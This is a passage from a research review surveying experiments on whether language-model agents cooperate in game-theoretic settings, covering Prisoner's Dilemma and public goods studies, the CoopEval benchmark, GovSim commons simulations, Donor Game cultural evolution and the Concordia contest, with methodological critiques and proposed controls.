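Four of the five 2023 authors and a new colleague later tested more directly what the language model adds, in *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model turn a general instruction to encourage cooperation into a policy that specifies whom to target, with what theme, how strongly and when. Cooperation reached 82.6% with these policies, compared with 76.0% with unstructured text. They then compared the language model with a hand-coded rule that used the same parameters. In stable conditions, the benefit the model added was statistically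 indistinguishable from zero. Most of the gain came from choosing targets by their place in the network, which doesn't require a language model.

The language model did better when the researchers rewired the network in the middle of a run. A system that let it issue new policies beat a rule that couldn't change from all eight starting points. But de Curtò and colleagues would need to compare the system with a hand-coded rule that picks new targets after the rewiring to show that the language model was responsible.

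De Curtò and de Zarzà have also become more cautious about cooperation itself. Their *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of choosing among persuasive policies for 80 simulated agents. Choosing purely for effect produced the most cooperation, 87.3%, but the lowest scores for the agents' autonomy and for fairness between well-connected and poorly connected agents. When fear and exaggeration were restricted and manipulation was penalized, cooperation was 77.0% and the other scores were higher. They conclude that cooperation isn't desirable in itself if it comes from manipulation. Their formulas largely build in this trade-off, since exposure to persuasion automatically makes an agent more cooperative and lowers its autonomy score. All three versions use a language model, so this study also lacks a control without one.

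### An experiment that would test the claim

A proper test of the 2023 claim could keep its 100 agents and changing network, with published payoffs and runs long enough for many consultations. It would need four versions that differ only in the advice:

- a language model advises the agents;
- nobody advises them, and β is 0;
- a fixed program always recommends cooperation;
- a fixed program recommends whatever most neighbours are doing.

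Every version should start from the same populations and networks, and the programs should give advice at the same moments as the language model. Researchers would run each version with and without a shock of known size and timing, such as forcing 15 agents to defect for a few rounds. They would report average payoffs as well as cooperation rates. They would also report payoffs per link, so that growth in the network isn't mistaken for a gain in welfare.

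The comparison would not need many runs. The confidence interval that de Curtò and de Zarzà published for ten starting points suggests that final cooperation in their 2026 system varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the 2023 simulation varies by a similar amount, about 24 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. One run of the 2026 system took about an hour and a half and made 4,000 calls to the language model. A simulation that used the model only for occasional advice would need far fewer calls.

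The claim about welfare would be supported if payoffs were reliably higher with the language model than without advice. If the program that always recommends cooperation did just as well, the gain would be due to the recommendation rather than the model's judgement. The claim about resilience would also require the group with the language model to lose a smaller share of its welfare to the shock than the other three groups, with each group's loss measured against its own undisturbed runs.

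## Do language models cooperate in one-off and repeated games?

The language models in the previous section gave advice and earned nothing themselves. In other studies, the model plays the game. Researchers describe the game in text, ask the model for a move and count how often it cooperates. The results depend on the model's age and developer, and at least as much on the goal the researchers give it.

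### Generous early models, and an unforgiving one

In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. The models seldom defected first, and they cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving towards opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3, the newest of the three, exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

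Forgiveness lowered scores against the random opponent. That opponent doesn't react to the other player's moves, so cooperating can't make it more likely to cooperate, and defecting in every round earns the most. But a model would have to infer this from the opponent's past moves.

GPT-4, released in 2023, was much less forgiving. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), after a single defection it defected for the rest of the game, even if its partner went back to cooperating. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) judged models by how well they played and found them particularly good at games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Playing well is not the same as cooperating, because defection can be the best choice even in a repeated game if the number of rounds is known, as the paper's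 2023 preprint points out. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player who cares only about points defects there. If both players will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round.

The story around a game also affected cooperation in an early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 played the same games in five settings and cooperated most when they were about sharing between friends, second most when they were about the environment, and less in the other three.

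### Reasoning and free-riding

In late 2024 and early 2025, developers released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares five such models with counterparts from the same developers that don't do this. Each model played each game in 100 separate trials, making one decision per trial. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs from the first section, multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, four players can each put 100 points into a pot that is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points.

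The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma, without | Prisoner's Dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B / with thinking | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
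| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

In every pair, the model with reasoning cooperated less than the one without, but the difference was very small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for defection.

The two models in a pair may also differ in other ways, so a second experiment gives cleaner evidence. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and answer again had a similar effect. In one five-step example, GPT-4o ended by "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had given it no goal.

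Some of the high cooperation rates are doubtful because Li and Shirado always listed the cooperative choice as Option A. In two further games, where Option A meant paying to punish someone who had behaved badly, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 100 times out of 100, so it may simply tend to choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times in one of the punishment games, so that tendency can't explain its cooperation.

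Li and Shirado also used the Dictator Game, and the results complicate the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. One player has 100 points and decides how many to give to another player, who has none and makes no decision. A player who wants only points gives nothing, but o1 gave 42 on average, compared with 50 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 28. So o1 gave points away when this added nothing to the total, but it usually refused to in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player receives twice what is given. Perhaps it follows a norm of fair division in the Dictator Game and the textbook argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

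Defection also reduced what groups earned. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points and groups of o1 agents earned 740. These figures match how much more a group earned than it would have if everyone had kept their points, a gain that can be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then cooperated less and the group as a whole earned less.

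Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference over 15 rounds with seven agents. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and can contribute any number of them. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, tokens for each one it contributes. The prompts describe these rules and, like Li and Shirado's, set no goal.

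| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
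| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, so the result may reflect that developer's training more than reasoning itself. For o3-mini, contributions rose with the effort setting, contrary to the overall result, although the highest setting had only one run.

In this game, agents also choose each round between a group without sanctions and one whose members can pay to reward or punish each other. Contributing can therefore be profitable if others reward it. This may be why DeepSeek-V3, which hardly ever cooperated in Li and Shirado's games, always contributed more than 5 tokens here.

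Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the agents to justify their decisions and had GPT-4o sort the justifications into categories. Agents in groups that became more cooperative used arguments about cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups that collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points) and the advantage of free-riding (by 28 points). One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

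A justification from Llama 3.3, the most generous model, suggests that cooperation can also come from a mistake. Llama's stated aim was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff unless others make up for it with rewards, which Llama mentioned separately. A model that reasoned better about the same aim might contribute less. These justifications are only suggestive, though, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

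### The baseline in CoopEval

CoopEval, the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, covers newer models. It mainly compares rules that make cooperation worthwhile, but it also measures how six models play one-off games without such rules. Three of its four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game and the Trust Game described earlier. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Two players who name $5 get $5 each, but naming $4 against $5 brings $6. Undercutting by $1 also raises a player's payoff when both name $4 or $3, so players who keep undercutting each other end up with $2 each.

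The average rescaled welfare across the four games was 0.072, barely above the score of 0 that universal defection would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases.

GPT-4o alone could account for a figure of about this size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the total, so rescaled welfare equals the share of cooperative moves. If one model in six cooperates half the time and the rest never do, that share is 1/12, or 0.083. Cooperating left GPT-4o with a score of −0.132, worse than if everyone had defected, while the other models scored between 0.085 and 0.143.

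Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. They used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. GPT-4o died out, Tewolde reports, and welfare fell to 0.021. (With binding contracts in place, the same six models reached 0.801 before any such selection.)

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that non-reasoning models now defect too, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. They tested two recent non-reasoning models and asked one of them, Qwen3-30B, to reason step by step. Only the other, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, had to answer directly. They suggest that newer models may defect without explicit reasoning because developers train them on text that earlier models produced while reasoning.

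### Selfish, or obedient?

CoopEval instructs every model to maximise its own points, which in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. A model that cooperates is therefore either disobeying or making a mistake. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation looks like a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues saw it identify the dominant action and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The instruction to be selfish suits the benchmark's main purpose. If a model also cared about the other player's points, the game might not be a dilemma for it, and researchers couldn't tell whether a contract had given it a selfish reason to cooperate. But the instruction also means the baseline can't show what a model would do without it.

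Li and Shirado's results suggest that the prompt strongly affects cooperation. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as CoopEval's, apart from a factor of 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of their trials but only about half of CoopEval's. Qwen3-30B without thinking cooperated in 100% of their trials and almost none of CoopEval's, although CoopEval may have used a different version. The goal sentence in CoopEval's prompt may not explain the whole gap, because CoopEval also asked both models to reason step by step, and Li and Shirado left open whether the players would meet again. Running the CoopEval baseline without that sentence would show how much of the defection comes from the models obeying it.

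A more direct test comes from *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in which models wrote strategies for playing a game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The table shows how much two strategies with the same attitude cooperated, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Aggressive | Neutral | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
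| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

So the same model can produce almost full cooperation or almost none. Neutral strategies were nearly as cooperative as those meant to be cooperative, which suggests that these models don't write selfish strategies unless asked to. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed fairly cooperative even when asked to be aggressive.

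Developers and users can also push models towards cooperation. Phelps and Russell (2025) used prompts to give GPT models a persona, such as altruistic or selfish. Tennant and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task, to steer models towards moral choices. Tewolde accepts that such methods can help but doubts that they are enough in an open system, where other agents may not have been prompted or trained in the same way. A model may also not follow an instruction to give up points when it is under strong pressure to earn more.

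Cooperation isn't always a sign of concern for others either. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated with copies of themselves, and just as much with a stranger whose choices they predicted would match their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who are sure to choose alike get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they don't, so even a player who cares only about points may cooperate. This reasoning is disputed because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

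### Recent models in repeated games

Some recent models often cooperate in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The models were told the number of rounds. The paper's sample prompt gives the rules, the history and a question, but doesn't tell the model to maximise points. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the models that nearly always defected in CoopEval, cooperated about 70% and 57% of the time.

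The last of the ten rounds is the most like a one-off game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, in more than half of ninth rounds, and never in the tenth. A player who wants only points and expects others to reward cooperation would behave much the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time in the first round and 57% in the last, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time.

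Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but allows that they may just not apply backward induction. Simple reciprocity, continued through the last round, would be enough to explain the numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If its opponents cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds, reciprocating at those rates would produce 57% cooperation in the tenth.

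The overall rates also depend on the opponents. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs such as "always defect", once per combination, while the 16 others also played each other. This difference is not enough to explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, since GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. But the exact size of the gap means little. The paper's two sets of experiments come to nearly 58,000 trials, but the stated total is 51,906.

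Affonso also reports opposite trends at OpenAI and Google. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The OpenAI trend may have more to do with model size than release date, because the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. In Li and Shirado's study, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the cooperative Option A in 96 of 100 trials. Affonso randomised the labels and order of the options, which strengthens the suspicion that the model chose Option A in the earlier study partly because it came first.

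Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, also found a lot of cooperation when they compared open-source models with people in repeated games. When players knew that their partner would change between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several of the models more than 80%. A new partner can't reward or punish what happened in an earlier round, so the models' cooperation is hard to explain as strategy, at least for a model that understands the game.

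The length of a model's memory may also affect cooperation. Liu and colleagues argue in *The Memory Curse* (2026) that a longer record of past play makes agents less likely to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found no such effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they varied the visible history only from two to four rounds.

The study also found that cooperation didn't depend on whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90%. Theory predicts no difference with these payoffs, so the result doesn't show that models ignore the future. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if players expect at least one more round on average, which is the case when the chance of another round is at least 50%. Testing values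 below 50% would show whether models respond to the incentive.

### Do models recognise the games?

Language models have probably been trained on many textbooks and articles that discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that recognises the game may repeat the standard answer instead of weighing the payoffs. This could make it more or less cooperative, since textbooks teach that defection is dominant in a single round but also praise tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, in repeated play.

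Researchers have tried to make models less likely to recognise the game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the game's usual wording. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters. Li and Shirado didn't tell models that the public goods game would be repeated, partly because models might know from the literature how to play the repeated version. Neutral wording reduces the problem, but a model can still recognise a game from its payoffs.

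Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they suspect this is because the game is simple or so common in training text. Familiarity probably isn't the main reason for the defection in their baseline, because the models also defected in the Traveler's Dilemma and the simultaneous Trust Game, which the researchers believe no one had tried on AI agents before. The models may still have read about these games. A better test would use newly invented games with the same incentives as the famous ones, ask models afterwards whether they recognised them, and compare the cooperation rates.

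## Can groups of agents keep cooperating over time and with unfamiliar partners?

Two agents that cooperate for ten rounds won't necessarily keep cooperating in a larger group, over a longer period or with strangers. Researchers have studied these harder conditions using shared resources that a group can exhaust, a giving game in which new agents inherit successful strategies, and a contest in which agents met partners and situations their developers hadn't seen.

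### A lake that five agents can empty

The fishing community of Piatti and colleagues, described earlier, is one of three scenarios on the GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) platform. The other two use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats a hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water.

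Five agents, all running on the same model, begin each month by privately choosing how much fish to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left. A moderator then announces each agent's catch, the agents discuss it in a group chat, and the remaining fish double. A run lasts at most twelve months, but the prompt mentions only "many months", so the agents can't reason backwards from a known last round.

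The sustainable catch in a full lake is 10 tons per agent. If each agent tries to catch 12 tons every month, the lake is empty within three months:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tons | 60 tons | 40 tons | 80 tons |
| 2 | 80 tons | 60 tons | 20 tons | 40 tons |
| 3 | 40 tons | 40 tons | 0 tons | 0 tons |

Each agent ends up with about 32 tons. It would have caught 120 tons by taking 10 a month for twelve months. After the first month, with 80 tons left, the group could still have saved the lake. Catching 8 tons each would have kept the stock steady, and catching 6 tons each would have restored it to full size.

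A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one agent catches 11 tons from a full lake while the others catch 10 each. The 49 tons left grow to 98, so the group can catch only 48 tons the next month, instead of 50, if the lake is to refill. If all five share this cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. Over the two months, the overfisher gains 0.6 tons and the group as a whole loses a ton.

The study covers 16 models from 2023 and 2024, with five runs per model in each scenario. The resource lasted twelve months in every run for only two of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery. It lasted that long in at least one run for ten combinations. For 30 combinations, it collapsed in the first month of every run.

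Agents that preserved the fish population didn't always catch many fish. GPT-4o agents caught an average of 71 tons each in the fishery, while GPT-4-turbo agents caught 109. GPT-4o's average comes to 5.9 tons a month, close to the 6 tons each in the rules' only example, where five fishermen catch 30 tons in total and the lake refills. The model may have used that example as a guide.

Success in one scenario was also a poor predictor of success in another. GPT-4-turbo lasted all twelve months in every fishery run and exactly two months in every pasture run, although both scenarios use the same arithmetic. Claude 3 Opus lasted about ten months in the pasture but only one in the river scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, fish, whereas the other scenarios link two, such as sheep and grass. This explanation fits the results for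 GPT-4-turbo but not for Opus, which did slightly better in the pasture than in the fishery.

### What discussion and a hint changed

To find out whether talking helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models with an overall survival rate above 10%. The table shows how many months the resource lasted on average, first with discussion and then without:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
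|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

The paper calls communication critical for cooperation, mainly because the share of catches above the sustainable level rose by 22 percentage points without it. But without discussion, the resource lasted longer in five of the twelve cases, less time in five and equally long in two. Overall, it lasted about one month less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discussion seems to have mattered a great deal for GPT-4o in the river scenario and for Opus in the pasture, and not at all for survival in the fishery.

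Overfishing can increase without shortening survival time because the measure counts how many catches exceed the limit, but not by how much. A catch of 11 tons counts the same as one of 50, and others can make up for a small excess by catching less. When discussion was removed, the share of GPT-4o's catches in the fishery that were too large rose from less than 1% to about 32%, but the lake survived every run.

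Piatti and colleagues also tried a hint based on universalization, which means judging an action by asking, "What if everybody did that?" They added a statement to each agent's memory that if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, there would be fewer fish next month. The program set this number to the current sustainable catch per agent.

With the hint, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. The resource lasted to the end of every run in 12 of the 42 combinations of model and scenario tested, up from 2. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, now kept it stocked for all twelve months.

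The improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning, since the hint includes the answer to a calculation that many of the models couldn't do. When told to assume that everyone catches the same amount, Claude 3 Haiku calculated the largest sustainable catch correctly only 9% of the time. Llama 3 70B was always right, but when simply asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time. With the hint, both models sustained the fishery for twelve months instead of one. The hint gave Haiku a number it could rarely calculate, and probably led Llama to use a calculation it could already do.

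Even with the hint, Llama still destroyed the pasture in the first month, although it calculated the limit there correctly in 97% of test questions. To separate the effects of the hint's two parts, researchers would need to test one version that only states the sustainable catch and another that only asks what would happen if everyone did the same.

These tests suggest that many groups collapsed because the models lacked foresight. Across the models, choosing a sustainable catch in a single test question correlated closely with survival time in the simulation. Stronger models tend to do better at both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that this skill caused the longer survival. But the role of foresight would explain why ability seems to help in GovSim and hurt in the one-off public goods games of the previous section. In GovSim, unlike in those games, even a selfish agent has a reason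 to hold back if it thinks ahead.

### Leaders and self-made rules

More recent studies use newer models, but they also change the game, so their survival rates aren't comparable with the original ones. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim and tests GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most groups have 8 agents, some have 20, and runs last at most six cycles. After each harvest, the stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of reliably doubling, so the same catch can be safe in one cycle and harmful in the next.

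In the groups with elections, four agents stand as candidates and the others vote. The researchers assign each candidate a personality. A competitive candidate wants to do better than the others, an individualistic one cares mostly about its own catch, a prosocial one cares about its own catch and the group's, and an altruistic one puts the group first. Each candidate writes a plan for the cycle, and the candidate with the most votes leads the group. Every agent then sees the leader's plan in its prompt when deciding how much to harvest. After the harvest, the leader sees what everyone caught, writes a report and opens the discussion.

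Faulkner and colleagues compare these groups with groups that have no leader and with groups that keep the same leader throughout. The table shows results for eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty, averaged over ten runs for each type of group:

| Leadership | Group's total catch | Cycles survived (of 6) | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected (average of three candidate mixes) | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
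| Always the same prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Always the same altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Always the same individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Always the same competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Across all models and settings, Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. They also report a 16.7% higher catch than under fixed leaders, but the fixed-leader average includes the competitive leader, whose groups emptied the lake almost at once. The permanent prosocial leader did better than the average elected leader in the table and in two similar sets of runs, one with deceptive prompts and one with 20 GPT-4.1 agents.

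Elections are therefore useful mainly for avoiding a bad leader when nobody knows in advance which candidate is good. In groups with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and the competitive one often got none. But the losers still shared the lake with the winner, and competitive candidates caught much more than the others. This is partly why equality was 0.79 in groups with elections, compared with 0.97 under the permanent prosocial leader.

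The large improvement over leaderless groups has several possible causes. One is that half the agents in the eight-member election groups have an assigned personality, and some of these agents fish very little. This can't be the whole explanation, because a single prosocial leader among seven ordinary agents raised survival from 0% to 90%, so the leader must have influenced the others. But a leader also provides a written plan and a report on everyone's catch, and a program that posted a sensible quota every cycle might work as well. The effect of the elections themselves is unclear because there is no comparison group in which the program picks the leader at random from the same four candidates.

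*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery in which agents can write and vote on their own rules. The rules can penalize large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-governance raised the chance that all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared in the harshest setting, where fishing alone can't support all five. The agents proposed laws, including some to remove members, that would have saved the rest of the group, but they voted them down.

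That result is hard to classify as success or failure. If researchers count only groups in which all five members survive, expelling someone can't improve the score, even when it would save the other four. People might also want such agents to refuse to sacrifice a member. The result does show that a group can have a workable rule available and still not adopt it.

### Passing strategies to the next generation

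Agents that share a lake can talk to an overfisher the next month. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) instead studied pairs of agents that never meet again. They used the Donor Game, in which one agent decides how much of its wealth to give up and the other receives twice that amount. If a donor with 10 units gives 5, it is left with 5 and the recipient gains 10, but the recipient has no later chance to repay the donor.

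Giving can still benefit the giver through reputation, if later donors are generous to those who have been generous. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. It requires donors to know something about the recipient's past, and the recipient's last gift alone isn't enough. A recipient that gave little may be stingy, or it may have been refusing to reward someone else who was stingy. Vallinder and Hughes therefore show the donor what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and what that partner's own partner had given before that.

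Each generation has 12 agents, which start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. Before the first round, every agent writes a short strategy. After the last round, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the others. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own versions. This repeats for ten generations, and the language model itself doesn't change. Agents are told to maximise their own units but aren't told the number of rounds.

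The possible gains are very large because gifts compound. If everyone always gives everything, the first round turns a pair's 20 units into 30, because the recipient keeps its own 10 and receives 20. The next round's donors then hold all the wealth, so it doubles every round. After 11 more rounds, each pair has 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units, or 30,720 per agent, compared with 10 if nobody gives.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models, all from 2024. Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents' average wealth increased over the generations. GPT-4o's declined in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose in several runs before cooperation collapsed. The models ranked the same when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the amount given instead of twice. In the example strategies the paper prints, a first-generation GPT-4o agent begins by giving 20% of its wealth and a tenth-generation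 one gives 6%. For Claude, the opening gift rises from 40% to 62%, and the later strategy includes detailed rules for giving less to agents who gave little.

There are at least two ways to explain Claude's increase. Generous agents might end up richest because others reward them, so their strategies spread by selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Or new Claude agents might make whatever advice they read more generous, and new GPT-4o agents might make it less so. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this too. They note that a proper test would have new agents from each model write strategies against a fixed background population.

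Claude agents also didn't always succeed, although the paper's discussion calls their success reliable. Cooperation took off in three runs and failed in two. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their wealth in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity will end in mutual defection. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would still have the three highest starting levels one time in ten. Researchers could test the threshold directly by giving first-generation agents strategies with a set level of generosity.

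### Punishment that few agents use

In a second version of the Donor Game, donors can also spend resources to punish recipients, who lose two units for every unit spent. This option can help sustain cooperation in experiments with people. In this game, it made Claude agents richer on average, made little difference to GPT-4o agents and made Gemini agents much poorer.

The Gemini agents punished in about one encounter in seven, which destroyed wealth on both sides. The Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters. Each generation plays the game twice, so five runs contain 7,200 encounters. If the 0.06% covers all of them, the Claude agents punished only about four times in the whole experiment.

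Actual punishment is very unlikely to have produced Claude's gains. The threat of punishment might have, since the prompt warned every donor that others could punish it too. Chance might also explain them, since Claude's results varied widely between runs in both versions. Vallinder and Hughes could test these two explanations by repeating each version more often and adding one with the same warning but no real option to punish.

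### Strangers in open-ended text

Agents in the Donor Game meet a new partner every round, but the partners run on the same model, play the same game and often follow related strategies. A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 gave agents less familiar partners and situations. It used Concordia, an open-source platform for text-based simulations. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens and keeps score.

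Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams entered an agent. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones, all variations on five settings:

- Contestants in a reality show talk to each other between rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
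- Friends try to agree on a pub, and some of the pubs turn out to be closed.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Teams supplied only the code around it, which handled things like memory, calculations and prompts. This kept richer teams from winning with a better model, but the contest measured how much code could improve one small model's performance, so it isn't good evidence of what current leading models can do.

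The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. In resident scenarios, most characters were copies of the submitted agent and a few followed a strategy the organisers had written. These scenarios tested whether a cooperative group remains stable and resists exploitation. In visitor scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others. The organisers' characters included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do. A few scenarios offered no real opportunity to cooperate, to check that agents could recognise this. The best entries also met each other in a final round.

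Points from a pub outing and a wage dispute aren't comparable, so Smith and colleagues rescaled them:

score = (points earned − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

If a scenario allows between 2 and 12 points and the agent earns 6, its score is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The agents were ranked with the Elo system, which comes from chess and rates players by whom they beat. The same three agents came top under three other ranking methods, so the winners didn't depend much on the choice of method.

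The average score was 0.426. The score measures points, which also depend on the partners' behaviour, so it doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. Results differed widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. A comparison with the organisers' baseline, which they call the rational agent, is more informative. Only five agents did significantly better than this baseline, and the rest were about as good or worse.

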